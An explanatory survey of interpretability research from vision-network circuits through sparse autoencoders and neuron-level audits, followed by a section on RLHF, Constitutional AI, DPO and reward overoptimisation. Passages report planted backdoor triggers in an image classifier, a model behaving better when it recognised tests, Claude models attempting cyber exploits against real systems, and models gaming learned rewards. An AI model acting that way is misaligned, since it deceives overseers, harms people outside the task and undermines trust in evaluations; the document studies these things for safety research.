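To explain how a network computes a neuron's response, researchers have to study the weights between neurons, not only what the neuron responds to. Bau traces this approach to the 1986 paper on backpropagation, in which researchers read the weights of a tiny network that recognised symmetrical rows of pixels and found a sensible algorithm. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried it on GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1. They describe a network as made of features, which are neurons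 or combinations of neurons that respond to something meaningful, and circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them.

Their clearest example detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels:

1. The first layers detect edges and lines. By a layer called 3a, there are also rough curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at one angle.
2. Each curve detector in the next layer, 3b, receives input from these rough detectors through small grids of weights, 5 × 5 positions in size.
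3. If a rough detector has the same angle as the final one, its positive weights trace the shape of the curve across the grid. Its activity adds to the total at each point where a piece of the right curve should be.
4. If a rough detector has the opposite angle, its weights are negative, so curves that bend the other way reduce the total.
5. The neuron adds everything up and outputs zero if the total is negative.
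6. Later layers combine curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.

The detectors form a family that together covers every angle.

The team checked this account in several ways. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a chosen neuron had responded to them. The strongest responses reliably came from curves. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, and many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Drawings of curves activated the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations.

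Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then set the weights of a small neural network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they report that its neurons respond to curves much as the originals do. This is a demanding test because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not produce a working copy.

In another circuit, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes circuits much harder to read, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

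Olah first tried to read neurons from their weights in 2018, and the team spent thousands of hours on the work. In March 2020 they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". That model was about six years old and had 6.8 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as AlexNet. By then, attention was moving to transformers.

One advantage of using an old model was that what the team learned from it also applied to other networks of the same general design. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet as well, although they describe this evidence as anecdotal. The circuits work shows that safety research can progress without the newest models.

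### Whether the tools help people

Three groups of studies put these tools to the test with people or with known answers.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well feature visualisations help people predict a neuron's behaviour. Participants saw images that represented what a feature map in InceptionV1 responds to most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With feature visualisations, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that activate the same feature map, which the team had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

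The experiments were small, with 10 people in the first and 23 in the second, but the second confirmed the first. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps that the inventors had picked as good examples did not score significantly higher than random ones. The task may favour photographs, because the two test images were photographs from the same collection, and it doesn't measure the main advantage claimed for feature visualisation, which is separating a curve from the clock that contains it. Even so, a method that took years to refine should beat a simple image search on some measurable task.

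*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the experiment on nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The networks included GoogLeNet, vision transformers and ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from the 2020s with 89 million parameters. Some of the networks had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

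None of the other networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People given photographs as the explanation scored around 80% on every network, but their scores fell sharply when the test images activated the units less extremely. These results don't necessarily contradict the ranking from Network Dissection, because Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts had a matching unit somewhere in a layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict what would activate a randomly chosen unit.

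One network did benefit from safety research. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's feature visualisations significantly more helpful, although photographs still worked better.

The test with the most direct bearing on safety is whether the tools reveal flaws that users do not already know about. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 by changing a small share of its training pictures. Each flaw linked a trigger to a wrong answer:

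| Type of trigger | Example | How often the example worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| A change of visual style | A jaguar-like style makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 98.1% |
| An object that occurs naturally | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 30.8% |

The team first gave 16 saliency methods pictures that contained a patch and measured how well each method's map highlighted the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The task would be harder in practice, because a user who does not know the trigger has no picture of it to examine.

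Casper and colleagues then measured how much seven methods that create images from scratch, including feature visualisation, helped people identify the triggers. These methods did better than saliency maps overall, because they do not need a picture of the trigger, but they left much room for improvement. The best existing method came from research on attacks and uses an image generator to create patches that fool the network but still show something a person can recognise.

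### What carried over to transformers

The concepts from this period transferred better than the tools. Researchers who turned to language models kept the idea that a network contains meaningful features, joined by weights into circuits that a person can read. They also inherited the problem of neurons with several meanings, and later built sparse autoencoders partly to deal with it. The randomisation test also works on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer.

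Feature visualisation transferred badly to other kinds of model. Its developers had tuned it mostly on GoogLeNet, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues left it out of their tests on vision transformers because no generally accepted version existed. It suits language models even less, because text is discrete. Grad-CAM in its original form needs convolutional feature maps, and Network Dissection needs labelled images. The catalogue of neurons in InceptionV1 is of little direct use for language models.

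### Dates for the three tests

By June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, researchers had developed saliency maps, Grad-CAM, feature visualisation and Network Dissection. The main independent tests of these methods all came later. The table includes partial successes and measures lags from AlexNet in 2012, as it does for adversarial defences.

| Test | Saliency maps | Feature visualisation | Circuits |
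|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | December 2013 (lag of about 1 year) | December 2013 for whole classes (about 1 year); much clearer images by November 2017 (about 5 years) | March 2020 (about 7½ years) |
| Independent testing | October 2018 for plain gradients and Grad-CAM (about 6 years), on a minimal test; most methods did poorly on planted flaws in 2023 | October 2020 (about 8 years), although photographs helped people more | Not clearly passed; the main checks came from the inventors |
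| Use in decisions about frontier models | No known case by December 2026 | No known case by December 2026 | No known case by December 2026 |

Borowski and colleagues note that people have used explanation methods in medicine and weather research. But Casper and colleagues could point to comparatively few cases in which interpretability tools had found a previously unknown flaw, so developers had little reason to rely on these tools when deciding whether to release a model.

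## Looking inside transformers, 2017 to 2026

The basic transformer design has lasted nine and a half years, nearly twice the time between AlexNet and the transformer. Interpretability tools that depend only on the architecture have had that long to mature. But researchers have also had more to explain as the largest models have grown from a few hundred million parameters to trillions.

### BERT and the dispute over attention

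Researchers first looked closely at BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters and 144 attention heads, the units that compute how much weight each word gives to the others. Anyone can print these attention weights, so transformers at first seemed easier to interpret than convolutional networks. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that track grammar, including one that links verbs to their direct objects.

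Other researchers trained linear probes on BERT. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it.

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that they could often swap the weights for very different ones and get almost the same answer. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an answer can have several valid explanations. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the new weights separately for each text, without training a model that would produce them. Both teams mostly tested LSTMs with an added attention layer. The problem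 also applies to transformers, because attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or how later layers use it.

### Induction heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic set out to explain the missing parts in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They started with the simplest transformers they could build, which had at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. They also left out the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers in a normal transformer, because they had made little progress in understanding them.

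At each word position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it. Elhage and colleagues wrote the output of one attention head at position i as

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The learned matrices W_O and W_V determine what the head copies, while A determines where it copies from, so a researcher can study the two separately. Because the outputs add up, the team could also rewrite a whole small model as a sum of paths from input to output and examine the paths one at a time.

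A model with no attention layers can only predict the next word from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also use earlier words, but it has no information about what came before each of them. A second layer makes induction heads possible, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains them with an invented name. Suppose a text mentions "Doctor Gigamuru" and later reaches the word "Doctor" again:

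1. A head in an early layer has added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Gigamuru" carries the record "preceded by Doctor".
2. At the second "Doctor", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with these records and gives most of its weight to "Gigamuru", where the record matches.
3. The head copies "Gigamuru" to the output, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word.

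This works even if the name never appeared in the training data. It is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses the text it has been given to improve at a task, without any change to its weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads also play a major part in in-context learning in large models. It covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, with causal evidence for the small attention-only ones and mostly correlational evidence for the rest. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a more direct test, in which researchers switched off all the induction heads in open models while the models were learning to predict made-up sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably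 had other ways to do the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The finding from a two-layer toy model therefore held up in working models, at least on a task that suits induction heads.

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit they had found in a real language model, GPT-2 small. OpenAI released that model in 2019, and it has 124 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The team traced this prediction to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce the attention that later heads give to the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the team switched off the last group, other heads partly compensated. This self-repair complicates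 research, because researchers often try to learn what a part does by removing it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers still could not interpret most neurons in the MLP layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was still superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

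Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a small network in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, so using pairs doesn't let this network represent more concepts than it has neurons. But four neurons have six pairs, and 512 neurons have 130,816.

The drawback of superposition is interference. In a network of four neurons, suppose the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is active at the same time as the feature for neurons 3 and 4. All four neurons fire, as they would if the features for neurons 1 and 3 and for neurons 2 and 4 were active. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Sparsity also lets researchers recover the features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains.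 They can look for a set of directions such that a few at a time are enough to rebuild the whole layer's activity.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to build models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, neurons still had several meanings, and Bricken and colleagues use a toy case to show why. In it, a model has one neuron and sees four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always has to guess between two words, but the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron with two meanings.

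The team then turned to sparse autoencoders, which untangle a model after its training. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. It works as follows:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the layer's neuron activations, x.
2. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, turns x into feature activations fᵢ, most of which are zero.
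3. The decoder, the second half, multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to rebuild x.
4. Adjust the weights of both halves to lower the loss, and repeat.
5. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and describe what they have in common.

The loss has two parts:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

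The first part measures how far the autoencoder's reconstruction is from x, and the second penalises the total activation of the features. The number λ sets the balance between them, and b is a constant offset.

Suppose "cat" raises neuron 1 by 3 and neuron 2 by 4, so x = (3, 4), and the offset is zero. The autoencoder could use one feature per neuron, with activations 3 and 4, or a single "cat" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. Both rebuild x perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two separate features and 0.5 for "cat", so training favours "cat". The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate its feature activations slightly, because reducing the activation from 5 to 4.95 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error and takes 0.005 off the penalty.

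In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published results on a language model that had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, and examined 4,096 features in detail. They found that a typical feature was much easier to interpret than a typical neuron. They also looked for a single number to measure how well an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

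### From one layer to commercial models

Scaling up took only seven months. In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model it had released in March. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the number of features at over 30 million. That was too many to label by hand, so another AI system described them. Researchers could also change what the model wrote by turning a feature up or down. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

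Circuit tracing followed in March 2025. Researchers used it mainly to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was about five months old. They replace the model's MLP layers with an approximation made of readable features, run a prompt, and compute how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They then draw the strongest connections as a graph. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento".

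This was a big advance on GPT-2 small, since it explained multi-step reasoning in a commercial model. However, Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had also found only a few circuits, by hand, in a model that Amodei expects to contain millions.

### Simpler tools did better

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming sentence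 in capitals. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The reverse happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, with a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt of the new kinds above a random harmless one. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the new prompts.

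The team had trained its original autoencoders on ordinary text. Training them further on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the probe. This is a case of poor transfer within one architecture, since training the model for chat made an existing tool less suitable without changing the model's design.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could use question marks as a shortcut. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe too, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could reveal similar flaws in data. They also tested autoencoder-based probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage. They add in *Takeaways From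 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately without a matching improvement on practical tasks.

So a tool that researchers had used on BERT in 2019 outperformed the one that had taken up much of the field's effort since 2023. As a result, Smith and colleagues cut back their work on autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the Google DeepMind team admits that it measured how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations when it should have measured whether they were useful. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether the approach could do what people hoped.

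The randomisation problem that Adebayo and colleagues found in saliency maps for image classifiers in 2018 also affects other interpretability methods. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to test it against.

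In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many universities had already drawn up a long list of unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They asked for better ways to split a network into parts and check the resulting explanations, and for clearer routes from understanding to practical use. Smith and colleagues refer to this list when they discuss the flaws of sparse autoencoders, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might miss "short" because "short" has its own feature. By December, Google DeepMind had added that most existing methods work poorly on agents and long chains of reasoning, where much of the worrying behaviour now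 occurs.

### The return to individual neurons

Some researchers have since questioned whether they needed sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

Nick Cammarata, who had studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, went further in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was the car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah, now points out that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car, and knows of no other published circuit of the kind needed to show superposition.

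Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained one. If this is right, part of the difficulty came from an early version of the design, and developers removed it by accident while improving performance. In this case, the ordinary work of a consolidation phase helped safety research.

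Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons interpretable. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

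A neuron's single function is sometimes visible only in its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of an Anthropic research programme. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

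In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open model with 35 billion parameters. They work at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they were studying to zero for each word, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

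These results have already drawn an objection about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per word to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, a full explanation of one prediction would have to cover about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest. In the open model that Tigges and colleagues had studied, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, once the count includes a part that they had left untouched. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

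All of these neuron results come from models with public weights. Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

### Pre-release audits and Amodei's target

The clearest case of interpretability contributing to a release assessment is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, which was suspiciously good. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved especially well when it did. Anthropic's researchers identified how the model's internal activity differed when it recognised a test, and turned this difference into a steering vector, a direction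 they could subtract from the model's activations as it ran. When they partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The method needed very little understanding of how the model worked. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But the method needed access to the model's internals, so an outside tester with only the public product could not have used it.

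Neurons may eventually be useful in audits too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. The neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, which fits the DeepMind result.

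In April 2025, five months before the Sonnet audit, Amodei published an essay in which he argued that AI as a whole was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. Anthropic's stated goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have a dependable "MRI for AI" that could diagnose a wide range of faults in even very advanced models.

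There is little sign that the 2027 goal is within reach. Finding one known problem, as in the Sonnet audit, is much easier than detecting most problems, including unexpected ones. Anthropic has kept working on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant from June. However, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but since about the end of 2025 has put more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had already made a similar change.

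This is partly because the need for interpretability has grown. Lindsey reports that Claude models have attempted cyber exploits against real people and systems, and that investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less in future. This supports Amodei's claim about the race, since interpretability has become more useful and models harder to check by other means.

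### Whether a stable architecture was enough

Researchers have caught up in one respect, which is the age of the models they can study.

| Result | Date | Model studied | Size | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that track grammar | June 2019 | BERT | 110 million parameters | 8 months |
| Transformer circuits | December 2021 | Toy models | Two layers at most, no MLP layers | Built for the study |
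| Induction heads in larger models | March 2022 | Anthropic's own models | Up to 13 billion parameters | Mostly built for research |
| Indirect-object circuit | November 2022 | GPT-2 small | 124 million parameters | 3 years 9 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | Toy model | One layer, 512 neurons | Built for the study |
| Sparse autoencoders at scale | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | Under 3 months |
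| Circuit tracing | March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | 5 months |
| Neuron audit | October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion parameters | About 18 months |

The stable architecture made this possible. Induction heads found in a two-layer model also turned up in models with billions of parameters, and researchers scaled sparse autoencoders from a toy model to a commercial one in seven months. If a new architecture had replaced the transformer in 2022, researchers would have had to redo much of this work. The long period of stability also gave them time to notice mistakes. Cammarata's reinterpretation came six years after the original claim about superposition, but it still applies to models in use.

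But it was not enough for a full understanding. One reason seems to be scale, since neuron counts kept rising. Another is that training changed. The behaviours that matter most for safety now involve chat, long reasoning and agents, which researchers could hardly have studied in GPT-2. Nobody could have practised suppressing test awareness on a model that did not have it, though how far interpretability in general needs frontier models is a separate question.

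Weak evaluation also slowed the field, as it had with image classifiers. Linear probes were available throughout, and a comparison like the one by Smith and colleagues was possible soon after October 2023. It came almost a year and a half later, after researchers had worked hard to improve autoencoders on measures that turned out to be poor indicators of their usefulness.

### Dates for the three tests

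Each lag starts in June 2017, and the table again includes partial successes. Linear probes and steering vectors share a row because both use a single direction in a model's activations. Probes measure the activations along that direction, and steering vectors change them.

| Method | Existence | Independent testing | Use in decisions about frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | December 2021 (lag of 4½ years) | 2025, on models of up to 3 billion parameters (about 8 years) | No known case by December 2026 |
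| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 (6 years 4 months) | Not passed: they did worse than linear probes in March 2025, though they help with exploring data | Not passed, although Anthropic tried them in the Sonnet 4.5 audit |
| Circuit tracing | March 2025 (7 years 9 months) | Not clearly passed | Not passed |
| Linear probes and steering vectors | 2019 for probes (about 2 years) | March 2025 for probes that detect harmful requests (7 years 9 months) | September 2025 for steering, in the Sonnet 4.5 audit (8 years 3 months) |
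| Individual neurons | January 2026 for tracing circuits (about 8½ years) | Under way; the first outside test, in November 2026, had mixed results | No known case by December 2026 |

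## Safety training for chat models in the GPT-4 period, 2022 to 2024

Researchers who worked on training chat models had only the 22 months between ChatGPT and o1, much less time than those who studied the transformer's architecture. GPT-4 was released four months after ChatGPT. But the researchers working on chat models had a head start, because RLHF was itself alignment work.

### Whether progress slowed

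The basic recipe stayed the same, and the top scores on Epoch AI's index hardly changed in the year that rivals took to match GPT-4, but prices fell quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-4 at its release, and $5 for the slightly better GPT-4o in May 2024.

Progress also depended on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first beat biologists with PhDs on the institute's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024. But in late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the best success rate was over 40%, and much of that growth probably came after o1.

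By August 2024, Leicht reported, investors were asking whether AI would become profitable, and some researchers doubted that language models suited tasks that require more independence. *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, which the think tank CFG published after o1 appeared, accepts that the gains from more pre-training (the initial training on text) may be shrinking, but presents o1 as a promising new way to turn computing power into capability. The faster progress since then supports CFG's view. The GPT-4 period was a short consolidation phase, and about as close to a plateau as recent AI has come.

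### How InstructGPT's training worked

Most of the period's alignment work built on the recipe for InstructGPT, from March 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some of them written by the contractors.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score.
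3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts and trained on the reward model's scores.

For a single pair, the loss in step 2 is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l the other answer and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability that a person would prefer it is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

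Step 3 does not simply maximise the score. The reward model learned from answers of the kind the original model wrote, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones. Training therefore maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model from step 1 gives to an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β. The final version also kept practising on ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

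*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the facts, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT was somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased.

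The training signal was noisy, since contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI also prioritized helpfulness during training and postponed resolving its conflict with harmlessness.

### Training with fewer human labels and less machinery

Anthropic had already tried to train for both with human feedback, and its assistant became evasive because crowd workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. Their method works as follows:

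1. Give a helpful model a prompt that tends to produce a harmful answer.
2. Ask the model to criticise its answer according to one of the principles, then to rewrite it. Repeat with other principles.
3. Train a language model on the final versions.
4. Have this new model write two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and ask a model which one fits a principle better.
5. Train a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these choices together with human judgements of helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

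Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its refusals. Outsiders can examine a short list of principles more easily than thousands of private labels, but the method relies on the judging model to apply the principles correctly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, simplified the training itself. They started from the objective in step 3 of InstructGPT's recipe, which has a known best solution. The ideal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same equation also works in reverse, so that any trained model implies a reward:

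$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. Putting the difference into the loss for the reward model gives

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 acted as judge and chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from standard RLHF.

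Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In July 2024, Meta used it to train Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion, so the method scaled well. DPO reduced the computation needed for preference training, but it has the same aim as RLHF and depends on the same human judgements.

### What happens when a model chases a learned reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model optimised too hard against it should eventually get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones and tracked the scores from both. The large model's score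 rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true score R followed simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the formula implies that the entire gain is lost at about 2.7 times the distance where the score peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict correctly the results for up to 60,000.

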